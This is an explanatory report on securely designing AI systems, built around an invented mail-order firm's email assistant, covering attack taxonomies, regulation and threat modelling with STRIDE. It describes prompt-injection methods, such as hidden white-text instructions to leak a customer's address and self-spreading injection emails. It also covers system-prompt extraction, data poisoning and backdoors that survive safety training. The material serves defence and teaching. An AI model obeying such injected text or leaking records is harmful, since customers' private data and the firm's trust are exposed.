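# Secure Design of AI Systems: Threat Modelling, Staff Awareness, User Growth and Model Choice

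## The parts of an AI system and the ways it can be attacked

Secure design means making security decisions about a system before building it. For a system that relies on artificial intelligence, developers decide what someone might attack, which staff need to know about it, which model to use and how much the system may do on its own. To make these decisions, they need some understanding of the system's parts and how attackers target them.

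Many AI systems now centre on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, defines the system as the model plus everything that puts it to use, including the user interface, the databases and the code that handles input and output.

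Suppose a mail-order firm that sells kitchen appliances gives its service desk an AI assistant. A customer writes to ask where her mixer is. A small model sorts her message into orders, complaints or junk. The assistant then reads the message, looks up her record and drafts a reply, which an employee checks and sends.

The language model inside the assistant is a large file of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusted these numbers until the model's output resembled its training data, which here means a large amount of internet text and several thousand of the firm's old emails with the replies that staff wrote. The firm's software places a page of standing instructions, called the system prompt, before each new email. These instructions are to be polite, keep to the returns policy and never offer a refund above £50. Tools are programs that the model can trigger by producing output in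 an agreed format, and the assistant has one that searches customer records and one that saves a draft. The customer records and the returns policy are stored data, and the software copies whatever looks relevant from them into the model's input. The users are employees, who work through an interface, a panel in their mail program with a box for requests such as "make it shorter". Customers never see the panel, but the text of their emails enters the model alongside the firm's own instructions, which creates much of the security risk.

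The firm made this model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means continuing its training on the firm's own small set of examples. Training a large model from scratch takes more text than most organisations can collect. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters. The firm's model runs on the original developer's computers, and the firm's software sends text to it and receives text back over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The firm therefore holds neither the parameters nor the original training data. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, it would hold the parameters but would usually know little more about the data.

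### What an attacker can damage

Vassilev and colleagues wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning* as a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They sort attacks first by what the attacker is trying to break, and these categories closely follow the three properties security engineers have long used: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

In the invented firm, confidentiality fails if the assistant puts one customer's address into a reply to another. Integrity fails if the assistant's output serves someone else's purpose, for example in a draft that promises a refund the firm does not owe. Availability fails if the assistant stalls and the morning's mail goes unanswered. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" where most of the security field uses "confidentiality". For systems that generate text, they add another aim for attackers, misuse, which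 means getting output that the system's owner has tried to block. An employee does this by coaxing the assistant into writing a convincing scam email, and such coaxing is usually called a jailbreak.

### The main kinds of attack

The OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* page groups evasion, prompt injection, extraction and resource exhaustion together because they all work through inputs to a system already in service. Data poisoning and supply-chain compromise usually happen before the system enters service.

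An evasion attack alters an input so that a model misclassifies it, often so slightly that a person would notice nothing odd. To get a fake invoice past the firm's mail sorter, a fraudster might swap a few letters for lookalikes. Researchers tend to use mathematical optimisation to find the smallest effective change, but real attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which the attackers had made with techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

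Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the user, as when an employee tells the assistant in the panel to disregard its rules and list every customer in Leeds. It is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads. A stranger could write to the firm about a broken toaster and add an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to look up customer 20417 and include her address in the reply. If the employee skims the draft, the address goes out. Vassilev and colleagues also describe emails that instruct a model to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, spreading the injection like a worm. The firm's assistant can only save drafts, which would slow such a worm considerably.

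Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how a model behaves. Email was one of its first targets. In 2008 researchers showed that training a spam filter on spam filled with words from legitimate mail made it block legitimate mail too. If the appliance firm retrains its model every month on its own inbox, anyone can add to the training data by emailing the firm. An outsider would control the emails but not the staff's replies, which makes the attack harder, typically because it takes more poisoned examples. A patient attacker might try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular odd phrase.

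Extraction attacks retrieve information that the system's owner meant to keep private. Language models memorise some of their training data, so if a request begins with the opening words of an old email from that data, the model may complete the email, including any phone number in it. Attackers can also extract the system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. A competitor could copy the model's behaviour by sending the firm's assistant thousands of questions and training a cheaper assistant on the answers. Researchers have also recovered one layer of the parameters of commercial language models through queries alone.

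Denial of service makes a system unavailable or too expensive to run. An attacker can simply flood the inbox with long emails or, more subtly, send one short email that instructs the language model to carry out a long, looping task before answering. If the firm pays for every token, these attacks increase its bill as well as causing delays.

A supply-chain compromise reaches the system through something the firm obtained from somebody else, such as a model, a dataset, a software library or a plug-in. Backdoored models are a risk specific to AI, and fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and further safety training. Problems in ordinary software components matter as much. Moia and colleagues note that ChatGPT leaked users' names, email addresses and payment details because of a problem with an open-source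 component.

### How these differ from ordinary software flaws

Much of the assistant is ordinary software with ordinary vulnerabilities. An attacker who steals an employee's password, for example, doesn't need to know anything about language models. But two features of the model have no good parallel in older software.

One weakness is that language models have no firm line between instructions and data. Most engineers first compare this to SQL injection, an attack on websites that build a database command by inserting whatever a visitor has typed. A visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this completely by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's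 National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such remedy exists for current language models. The model only processes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Developers can mark the customer's email as data, or train the model to give the firm's instructions priority. Both make an attack less likely to work, but neither creates a boundary that the machine enforces.

This argument rests on how present models work, so a different design could in principle overturn it. That design would still face another difficulty, which Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Devil is in the Context*. Their example is the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below", found in a document. The sentence is content to report if the user has asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the system to do what the document requires. The problem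 is acute for the appliance firm because its customers write in to ask for things. "Please send my invoice to this new address" is a routine request from the customer but an attack from someone posing as her. Software that removed every instruction from incoming mail would also remove the requests the assistant is meant to handle.

The other feature is that a model's behaviour comes from data. When an ordinary program misbehaves, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and rewrite them. A model's faults lie somewhere in billions of parameters, and inspection may not reveal them. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the training data. Defences have a poor record for a related reason. Most have only been shown to work in tests, and a cleverer test can defeat them,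 whereas cryptographers can prove that some of their algorithms are secure under stated conditions. One research team that set out to break published defences against evasion got round 13 of them. Vassilev and colleagues and David C draw much the same conclusion, that designers should assume some attacks on the model will succeed and plan the rest of the system accordingly.

### Threat, vulnerability, risk and attack surface

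People use these words loosely, and the looseness causes real confusion when a team tries to decide what to fix.

A threat is a way someone could deliberately harm a system or the people who depend on it, such as a stranger obtaining a customer's home address through the assistant. A vulnerability is a weakness that would let the threat succeed. The assistant has at least two: the model may follow instructions in an email, and the search tool returns any customer's record regardless of who wrote in. Risk depends on likelihood and consequence. NIST's definition, which Vassilev and colleagues adopt, makes it a measure of how far an event threatens an organisation or system and how severe the outcome would be. The same leak is a modest risk for a toaster seller but a grave one for a women's refuge. The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put something into a system or get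 something out of it. For the assistant, these include the inbox, the employees' request box, the returns policy, the old emails in the training set, the model's supplier and the outgoing replies.

A design change can affect vulnerabilities, threats, risk and the attack surface differently. If developers restrict the search tool to the record of whoever sent the email, they remove a vulnerability and reduce the risk. The threat remains because strangers still want addresses, and the inbox is as open as before. If the developers later let the assistant browse the web, they immediately enlarge the attack surface, even if nobody has found a weakness there yet.

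### Two catalogues of attacks

Designers can draw on published lists of attacks. The latest edition of the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, from March 2025, classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, but does not rank them. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks them in its Top 10 for LLM Applications and published the current edition in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, all ten categories carried over from the 2025 edition, but eight changed places. OWASP has kept a separate list for autonomous agents since December 2025.

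SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order. Set against the kinds of access that Vassilev and colleagues attribute to attackers, it lines up roughly like this:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Nearest entry in the OWASP list |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Control of an input to the model | None of its own |
| Direct prompt injection | A user's access | 1, prompt injection |
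| Indirect prompt injection | Control of material the model reads | 1, prompt injection |
| Data poisoning | Control of some training data | 5, data and model poisoning |
| Extraction | Ability to send queries | 2, sensitive information disclosure; 8, hidden context exposure; 6 for copying a model |
| Denial of service | Ability to send queries, or control of material the model reads | 6, unbounded consumption |
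| Supply-chain compromise | Control of a component from outside | 4, supply chain |

Four of OWASP's entries have no row here: excessive agency (3), misinformation (7), vector and embedding weaknesses (9) and improper output handling (10). Excessive agency is a vulnerability in which developers have given a system more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. Misinformation can arise without an attacker, when a model produces a plausible falsehood, so it is not a threat in the sense above. The list is a sound set of concerns, but a team that treats all ten as threats will mix causes with consequences.

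OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents for this edition, and the two did not match on the top entry, prompt injection. On incident counts alone, it would have missed the top ten, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may well be right, but it is hard to check from outside, and the low count could equally mean that the experts overrated the danger. The evidence on sensitive information disclosure is stronger, since practitioners' rankings and the incident record correspond closely. Customer records are therefore a priority for the appliance firm by either measure.

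## What secure design requires before development starts

Knowing how attackers reach an AI system helps the appliance firm only if it changes what the firm builds. Most official advice on this derives from the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK National Cyber Security Centre issued in November 2023 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 16 other countries. Contributors included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are among the companies the guidelines address. The guidelines divide the life of an AI system into four stages, with design first, followed by development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

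### Secure design and the terms around it

The similar term "secure by design" refers to a policy under which the maker of a product takes responsibility for its security throughout its life, instead of leaving customers to protect themselves. The UK National Cyber Security Centre and its partners argue that people who use an AI component, including companies that build on it, usually can't see enough of it to judge the risks. The appliance firm is both a customer of the model's developer and the provider of the assistant to its own service staff. The developer should therefore fix the risks it can inside the model and warn the firm about the rest, and the firm should do the same for its staff with the assistant. A company could do careful design work and still fall short of this policy, for example by refusing to patch the product a year later.

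"Secure by default" means that a product arrives with its safest settings switched on, and anyone who wants a riskier one has to choose it. In the firm's case, the search tool might at first be limited to the record of whoever sent the email, and a supervisor could widen its access.

AI safety covers harm from AI systems whether or not anyone is attacking them. If the assistant invents a 90-day returns period and a customer relies on it, that is a safety problem. It is also a security problem if hidden text in an email made the assistant invent it, although the harm to the customer is the same. Misuse is harder to classify. The NIST taxonomy counts it among attackers' aims, but *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned and Sotiropoulos wrote, leaves it out of scope, while noting that several security controls, such as access limits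 and monitoring, also make misuse harder. The 2023 guidelines don't fully separate safety from security either, since the agencies want teams to plan for a component that "behaves unexpectedly", which can happen without an attacker.

### Does the task need AI?

The first question, before any of the design duties, is whether to build an AI system at all. The UK National Cyber Security Centre expects a team to be confident that AI is the most appropriate way to do the job. Deciding against AI can remove more risk than any later control.

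Sotiropoulos says a company that wants a chatbot for simple summaries, or for judging whether a message is friendly or hostile, should consider an algorithm built for that one task, because a large language model adds complexity and risk. He also says a company that must explain its fraud decisions should prefer a simpler, more explainable model to a deep neural network. In his account, an organisation that chooses a model without considering which one it needs can end up with an unnecessary system and a larger attack surface.

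Suppose most of the appliance firm's mail comes from customers asking where their parcel is. A tracking page with a login could show them this without using a language model, so it would not be open to prompt injection. The firm might then keep the assistant for complaints, which take real work to answer. The business could still be attacked, since a tracking page has its own flaws and an employee can fall for a scam email. Engineers know how to fix the common flaws in web pages, but not yet prompt injection, for the reasons given in the last section.

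This duty's weakness is that it has no threshold. A team with a budget for an AI project will rarely decide against the project. The UK government later strengthened the duty a little by requiring a written assessment of the business problem and the security risks, which sceptical colleagues can challenge.

### The four duties of 2023

The agencies list four duties at the design stage. One is raising awareness, which means that senior leaders understand the main threats, developers keep up with new ones and learn secure coding, and users get guidance. Before approving a tool that reads email, the service manager at the appliance firm should know that an email can contain instructions.

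Threat modelling means writing down who might attack the system, how, and with what consequences. The UK National Cyber Security Centre wants teams to consider harm to users, the organisation and wider society as well as to the system. It adds that sensitive data may make a system a more valuable target, and that some threats may grow as attackers come to see AI systems as worth the effort.

Designing for security as well as functionality and performance takes in most of the practical choices:

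- The team decides whether to train a model, adapt one or call one through an API, and checks the security of any supplier it picks.
- It treats a downloaded model as untrusted code, because loading the file could run a program hidden inside it. The agencies therefore recommend scanning such files and opening them in isolation.
- It restricts the actions that the model can trigger, and gives each user and component only the access their work requires.
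- It controls what leaves the organisation. An employee might have to log in and confirm before sending sensitive text to an outside API.
- It avoids giving attackers more detail than users need. If the firm's mail sorter displayed a precise score beside each message, a fraudster with access to the score could adjust a fake invoice until it passed.

The last duty is to weigh security when choosing a model. The agencies mention the model's size, how well people can interpret its outputs, the quality and sensitivity of its training data, and where its components came from.

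The agencies intend the threat model to inform both the design and the choice of model, but the choice of model also changes the threat model. If the firm swaps its API for an open-weight model on its own server, the supplier's staff are no longer among the people who might see customers' emails, and the server becomes something worth attacking. If the team doesn't update its threat model after choosing a model, the threat model will describe a different system from the one it builds.

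### From guidelines to a European standard

The 2023 guidelines are advice, written in phrases such as "you consider" and "you apply". The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) turned them into numbered provisions that someone could check. In a 2024 government consultation, 80% of respondents supported the plan, though they may differ from the people who will have to do the work.

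ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, then adopted the text almost word for word. It published a technical specification in April 2025 and approved the European standard EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025, under the title *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the European standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

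Both texts use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so an organisation can ignore a "should" and still claim to follow the text. Surprisingly, they require developers and operators to analyse threats but only recommend that their threat modelling cover AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning, and include regular reviews. An organisation could meet that provision with an analysis that dealt mainly with stolen passwords, although another provision would still require it to record AI security risks. Similarly, the texts require an organisation to investigate an outside provider's security but only recommend that it make sure the provider follows the standard.

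| Duty | UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2023 | UK government and ETSI, 2025 | Who mainly bears it since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise awareness | Separate duty | Required, with training suited to each role | Developers, system operators, data custodians |
| Model the threats | Separate duty | Analysis required, coverage of AI-specific attacks recommended | Developers, system operators |
| Design for security as well as function | Separate duty | Mostly required | Developers, system operators |
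| Weigh security when choosing a model | Separate duty | No principle of its own | Developers, system operators, through other provisions |
| Enable human responsibility | Oversight appears in a list of considerations | Separate principle, mostly recommended | Developers, system operators |

In 2023, the agencies had mostly addressed "providers". The UK government divided the work among developers, who create or adapt a model or system; system operators, who put it into use; and data custodians, who control the data and permissions it relies on. One organisation can have several roles. The appliance firm fine-tuned its model, runs the assistant and controls the customer records, so it has all three roles and can't pass much of the work to anyone else. Its employees are end-users.

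Its customers don't fit any of the categories. They don't use the assistant, so they aren't end-users. The remaining category, "affected entities", covers people who are *not* directly affected by AI systems or by decisions based on them, which excludes a customer whose address has gone to a stranger. This is probably a drafting error, but ETSI copied it into the European standard.

The main addition is human responsibility. Designers should build in ways for people to oversee the system and make its outputs easy for the responsible person to assess. These are recommendations, as is telling users about prohibited uses. The only requirement applies when an organisation counts human oversight as a risk control. It must then design, verify and maintain technical measures that support that oversight. This is sensible, because the appliance firm relies on an employee to check each draft, and someone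 who handles 200 drafts a day will probably start to skim. To meet the requirement, the firm might display the source of every address in a draft and highlight any that doesn't belong to the sender.

The standard also adds that developers must tell system operators about any threat they can't resolve, and operators must tell end-users. Prompt injection is an obvious candidate, so a language model supplier that follows the standard has to disclose it.

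Model choice is no longer a separate principle, but parts of it remain in other requirements. Developers must manage the risk from functions that a system doesn't need, such as image processing in a model used only for text, and an operator that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the decision in writing. But neither text repeats the 2023 guidelines' advice to compare candidate models on security.

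Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which co-signed those guidelines, published its own voluntary *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024. The Singapore guidelines list only two items under planning and design: raising awareness and competence, and carrying out a security risk assessment. Model selection comes under development. The two sets of guidelines cover much the same content, so the line between design and development seems to be partly a matter of convention.

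### What the law requires

The 2023 guidelines, the UK Code and the Singapore guidelines are all voluntary. A European standard is also voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Contracts may well do so, since organisations that follow EN 304 223 should look for suppliers that follow it too. Other laws still apply, so the appliance firm has to protect the personal data in its customer records whether or not an AI system reads them.

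The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a binding duty of secure design. Under *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, providers must design and develop high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs that cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Prompt injection fits the article's general wording, although the article doesn't name it.

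Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An assistant that drafts replies about toasters would ordinarily fall outside both groups.

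The lawmakers gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and listed for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one harmonised standard had appeared by then, on quality management. The cybersecurity standard for Article 15 is still a draft, which went out for comment in May, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). EN 304 223 therefore doesn't give a provider that presumption, even though it covers many of the same topics.

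The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements, provides a second way to comply. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk AI system covered by the Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain of the Act's conditions.

The Act's high-risk rules will mostly not apply to systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could weaken security, because a provider that discovers a deep flaw in an older system may hesitate to redesign it if the redesign would bring the system under the rules.

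Two related duties already apply. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to protect them adequately. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in both Article 55 and Article 15. Organisations that provide or use AI systems must also support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union weakened this duty in July 2026 and no longer expects organisations to guarantee any particular level of understanding, so the voluntary Code now sets a higher standard for staff awareness than the law does.

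### Is it cheaper to act early?

The UK National Cyber Security Centre says that following secure by design principles takes significant resources but "will prevent costly redesigns later". This is true only if design flaws cost more to fix later, a team can foresee them, and looking for them early does find them.

Whether a design review saves money depends on the cost of late fixes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a review costs the appliance firm £1,000 and the plan contains one serious flaw, which would cost another £1,000 to correct on paper. If correcting it after launch would cost £10,000, catching it early saves £9,000 in repairs, so the review pays for itself on average if its chance of catching the flaw is better than one in nine. If the late fix would cost £2,000, the review has to catch the flaw every time to break even. If the late fix costs no more than the early one,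 the review can't pay for itself through cheaper repairs.

Software engineers have long assumed that problems cost more to fix later in a project. Boehm and Basili wrote in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is often 100 times as expensive as doing so during requirements and design. They put the ratio nearer five to one for small, non-critical systems, which people who repeat the larger figure tend to leave out.

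*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2017) tested the assumption that issues take more effort to resolve the longer they are left. The researchers used records from 171 software projects carried out between 2006 and 2014 to compare the effort of resolving issues soon after they arose and in later phases. Late fixes did not take consistently or substantially more effort. The researchers concluded that the effect may occur only in certain kinds of projects and that nobody should treat it as a general law.

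This is fairly strong evidence against quoting a standard multiplier, but it is less relevant to secure design. The projects all used the Team Software Process, in which developers log their time and review their work closely, and late fixes may take such teams little effort because their designs are tidy. Most of the issues were also ordinary defects, and a typing error in a billing routine is a different sort of problem from a decision to let a language model read every customer's record. The study measured the effort of repair, which doesn't include any harm an attacker does before the fix.

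That omitted harm is a good reason to find the flaw before customers depend on the system, but it doesn't by itself justify looking for it before anyone writes code. If the flaw has a one-in-ten chance of causing a leak that would cost the firm £50,000, the expected loss is £5,000. The £1,000 review is then worthwhile if it has a better than one-in-five chance of catching the flaw, even if it saves nothing on repairs. But a security test in the week before launch could prevent the same leak.

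Considering security at the design stage matters most for decisions that are hard to reverse by the time anyone tests them. Restricting the search tool to the sender's record might take an afternoon, whether the firm does it in the first month or the tenth. But if the firm fine-tunes its model on thousands of old emails and then discovers that the model repeats customers' phone numbers, it has to clean the data, train again and rerun its tests. Backdoors are also hard to remove, since they can survive further training. A small firm with two days for secure design would do well to spend most of that time on training data, suppliers and whether it needs the model, and to leave easily changed settings for later.

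Teams can anticipate the many kinds of attack listed in published catalogues, but a team designing a language-model product in 2021 would not have found prompt injection there, because the term dates from 2022. The official texts allow for such gaps. Under the agencies' 2023 guidelines, teams should reassess their choice of model as research advances, and ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Whether early effort finds even the foreseeable threats depends on how well threat modelling works, which researchers have tested by experiment.

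### When there is no clear design stage

The official texts assume that a team designs a system, builds it and then runs it. Many AI systems don't develop that way.

Suppose the appliance firm's supplier replaces the model behind its API six months after launch. The assistant may now respond differently to hidden instructions, so its earlier test results are no longer reliable. EN 304 223 requires the firm to re-run evaluations on released models that it intends to use, and to tell its staff before an update. The supplier must notify the firm of security updates, but the standard only recommends that it treat a major update as a new model and test it again, and that it offer previews or fixed versions of its API. The firm may therefore not hear about a change in time to tell its staff. It can solve this at the design stage by choosing a supplier that will agree to a notice period and a fixed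 version, and by keeping a set of hostile emails to run against each new model. It also helps to place limits outside the model, such as a search tool that can return only the sender's record, whichever model calls it.

Prototypes cause a different problem, because they can come into everyday use before anyone has decided to create a system. For example, an employee builds a trial version of the assistant over a weekend, using a copy of the inbox and a password that gives access to the whole customer database. Colleagues like it, and by the end of the month six of them use it every day. The UK government exempts academics whose systems are only for research and will never go into use, but this employee isn't an academic, and nobody decided at the start whether the system would go into use. The required assessment of whether to create it never happened because nobody realised they were creating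 a system. A firm can deal with this by making the design duties start at an event it can observe. The first time a prototype uses real customer data is a good choice, because that is when an attack could first harm somebody and when the hard-to-reverse decisions about data begin.

The distinction between design and development is weakest when AI agents write the code. An employee can describe the assistant to a coding agent in the morning and have a working version by lunch. The agent will have made design decisions, such as which software libraries to use, what the search tool can read and where to store the logs, possibly without anyone considering them. ETSI has no provision specifically for code that an AI agent produces, but it requires threat modelling to address the security risks of any new or changed configuration option, at any stage of a system's life. That rule can be applied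 without a separate design stage.

If an agent can rewrite a program in an hour, fixing code late takes less work, which somewhat weakens the traditional argument for early design. But the agent can't retrieve a leaked address, or remove a memorised phone number from a model by editing the program around it. So the firm still has decisions to make before it gives the agent its first instruction, mainly about which data the assistant may learn from, which records it may reach and what it may do without an employee's approval. It can include these limits in the instruction and have a person check the finished code against them before connecting it to the customer database. If the agent produces dozens of changes a day, the firm can't realistically review each one in full, but it can have a person review only those that affect data, permissions or suppliers.

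## How to build a threat model for an AI system

A threat model is a written account of a system's parts, what is worth attacking, who might attack it and how, and what the team will do about these threats. The appliance firm needs one before it can sensibly decide which records its assistant may access and which actions need an employee's approval.

Researchers use "threat model" more narrowly, to mean a statement of what one attacker wants, knows and can do. A paper on prompt injection might assume an attacker who can send one email and knows which language model the target uses, but can't see its system prompt. The paper's results then hold only for attackers like that. An outsider who can only send email can't carry out an attack that needs the model's parameters, but someone who works for the model's supplier might. For this reason, the worked example in *AI Threats*, a No Starch Press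 book chapter, has two diagrams, one for a person who can only send requests through an API and one for a person inside the environments where engineers train and run the model.

An engineer who reads a paper about a new attack has to decide whether the attack belongs in the firm's threat model. It does if anyone who might attack the firm has the knowledge and access that the paper assumes. What the firm publishes can give attackers some of that knowledge or access. In *Machine learning principles*, the UK National Cyber Security Centre points out that a company that reveals it fine-tuned an open model gives attackers a closely related model to practise on.

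### Risk assessment and red teaming

The official definitions barely distinguish threat modelling from risk assessment. In EN 304 223, ETSI defines threat modelling as a process to "identify and address" security threats and risk assessment as a process of "identifying, analysing and mitigating" them, so a team could do either and claim to have done both.

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-step method that separates threat modelling from risk assessment. In the first six steps, a team sets a security goal, draws the system, lists its assets, looks up possible threats, keeps the relevant ones and chooses controls. A team designing a system can stop there with a complete threat model. The seventh step is risk assessment, which estimates the harm that remains. An expert gives a best and worst case for the loss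 from one incident and for the number of incidents, with a level of confidence in each. A program then draws from those ranges 100,000 times and reports an optimistic, a middle and a pessimistic loss. Most threat models include a rough version of this step, because a team needs to rank its threats to decide which to address first.

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to see what works. It needs something to attack, so it usually follows the first threat model, which can supply its targets. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) cites researchers who successfully attacked an application built on ChatGPT using an improvised threat model. A successful attack proves that a threat is real, but a failed one proves much less because the next attacker may have more skill or time.

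### Drawing the assistant

Teams usually begin with a data flow diagram, which shows the system as outside parties, processes that act on data, stores that hold it, and the flows between them.

For the email assistant, the outside parties are the employees, the model's supplier and anyone who can send an email, including customers. The processes are the mail sorter, the assistant's own software, the language model, the search tool and the tool that saves drafts. The data stores are the inbox, the customer records, the returns policy, the system prompt and the drafts folder.

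An email goes from its sender to the inbox and then to the sorter. If the sorter labels it an order or a complaint, the assistant's software combines the email with the system prompt and the relevant part of the returns policy, and sends the combined text over the internet to the language model. The model sends text back. If that text is a search request in the agreed format, the software runs the search tool, which reads the customer records, and passes the result to the model. Once the model returns a reply, the draft tool saves it, and an employee reads it and sends it to the customer.

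The firm also needs a second, smaller diagram for training, showing old emails and staff replies going to the supplier and a fine-tuned model coming back. Von der Assen and colleagues advise including data collection in the diagram even when somebody else trained the model, because attackers can reach the system through that stage whether or not the firm can see it.

Diagrams of real systems grow quickly. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied a small German company whose software reads customers' emails and writes market reports for them. The diagram of this software had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties, and the researchers limited their analysis to the parts that used generative AI.

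The next job is to mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. No Starch Press divides its example into a low-trust zone for users, a medium-trust zone for the API that receives their requests, and a high-trust zone for the models and databases, on the grounds that the organisation controls them. That is a risky assumption for a language model. The model may run on a well-guarded computer, but a stranger's email can determine what it produces, so its output deserves no more trust than the email does. The appliance firm would do better to draw a boundary between the model and its tools. Its full list might be:

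- Emails enter the inbox from the internet.
- The supplier's computers return text to the firm.
- The model's output triggers the search and draft tools.
- A draft reaches an employee's screen and then goes out in the firm's name.
- Old emails enter the training set.

### Assets, attackers and STRIDE

The team can use the diagram to list the assets worth protecting. In *MATRA*, a method for AI agents (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), the system's owner rates how badly the business would suffer if each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability failed, using low, moderate or high. For the appliance firm, a leak of customer records would rate high. The returns policy is already public, so its confidentiality hardly matters, but its integrity does, because the assistant repeats it to everybody. Less obvious assets include the password for the supplier's API, which a thief could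 use to run up a bill, and the firm's name on outgoing mail.

The team then lists attackers. No Starch Press summarises a five-level scale of attackers from a report on protecting the parameters of AI models by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The lowest level is roughly one person with some professional skill, several days and up to $1,000. Organised criminals and disgruntled employees are both at the middle level. The highest level is a state that puts the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion into one operation over several years. A company that sells toasters, for example, can reasonably ignore the top two levels.

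Van hamme and colleagues similarly exclude anyone who has no credible motive or no way to reach the system they study. Sorting attackers by skill removes fewer threats than one might hope. The researchers rate a malicious customer's technical ability as low, but that customer can still attack the system because it accepts email from customers and the attack mainly requires writing a convincing message.

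STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, helps the team to think of what these attackers might do. Its six letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (altering data or code without permission), repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers that nobody granted). The team asks which of the six could affect each element of the diagram. By convention it checks outside parties for spoofing and repudiation, data stores and flows for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and processes for all six. A first pass over the assistant might produce this:

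| Element | Category | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Spoofing | A stranger writes from an address that resembles a customer's and asks for her invoices |
| Employee | Repudiation | Someone promises a £500 refund and blames the assistant, and no log shows who edited the draft |
| Mail sorter | Denial of service | A flood of junk delays every genuine message |
| Flow to the supplier | Information disclosure | Somebody at the supplier reads customers' emails |
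| Language model | Elevation of privilege | Text in an email triggers the search tool, which its sender has no right to use |
| Search tool | Information disclosure | The tool returns a record that has nothing to do with the sender |
| Returns policy | Tampering | An insider changes 30 days to 300, and the assistant tells every customer |
| Drafts folder | Tampering | Someone with a stolen password changes the bank details in a reply |

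STRIDE works well for the search tool and the returns policy, which are ordinary software and data. It is vaguer about the parts that learn. Data poisoning fits under tampering, and prompt injection fits under several categories, but someone who has never heard of these attacks is unlikely to think of them from the category names. The team therefore makes a second pass with a list of attacks on AI. It checks the sorter for evasion, the old emails for poisoning, the language model for prompt injection and extraction, and the supplier for a backdoored model.

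Sotiropoulos advises that this pass also cover functions nobody uses. If the appliance firm's model can read images, a photograph of a broken toaster could contain written instructions that a filter checking only the text of emails would miss.

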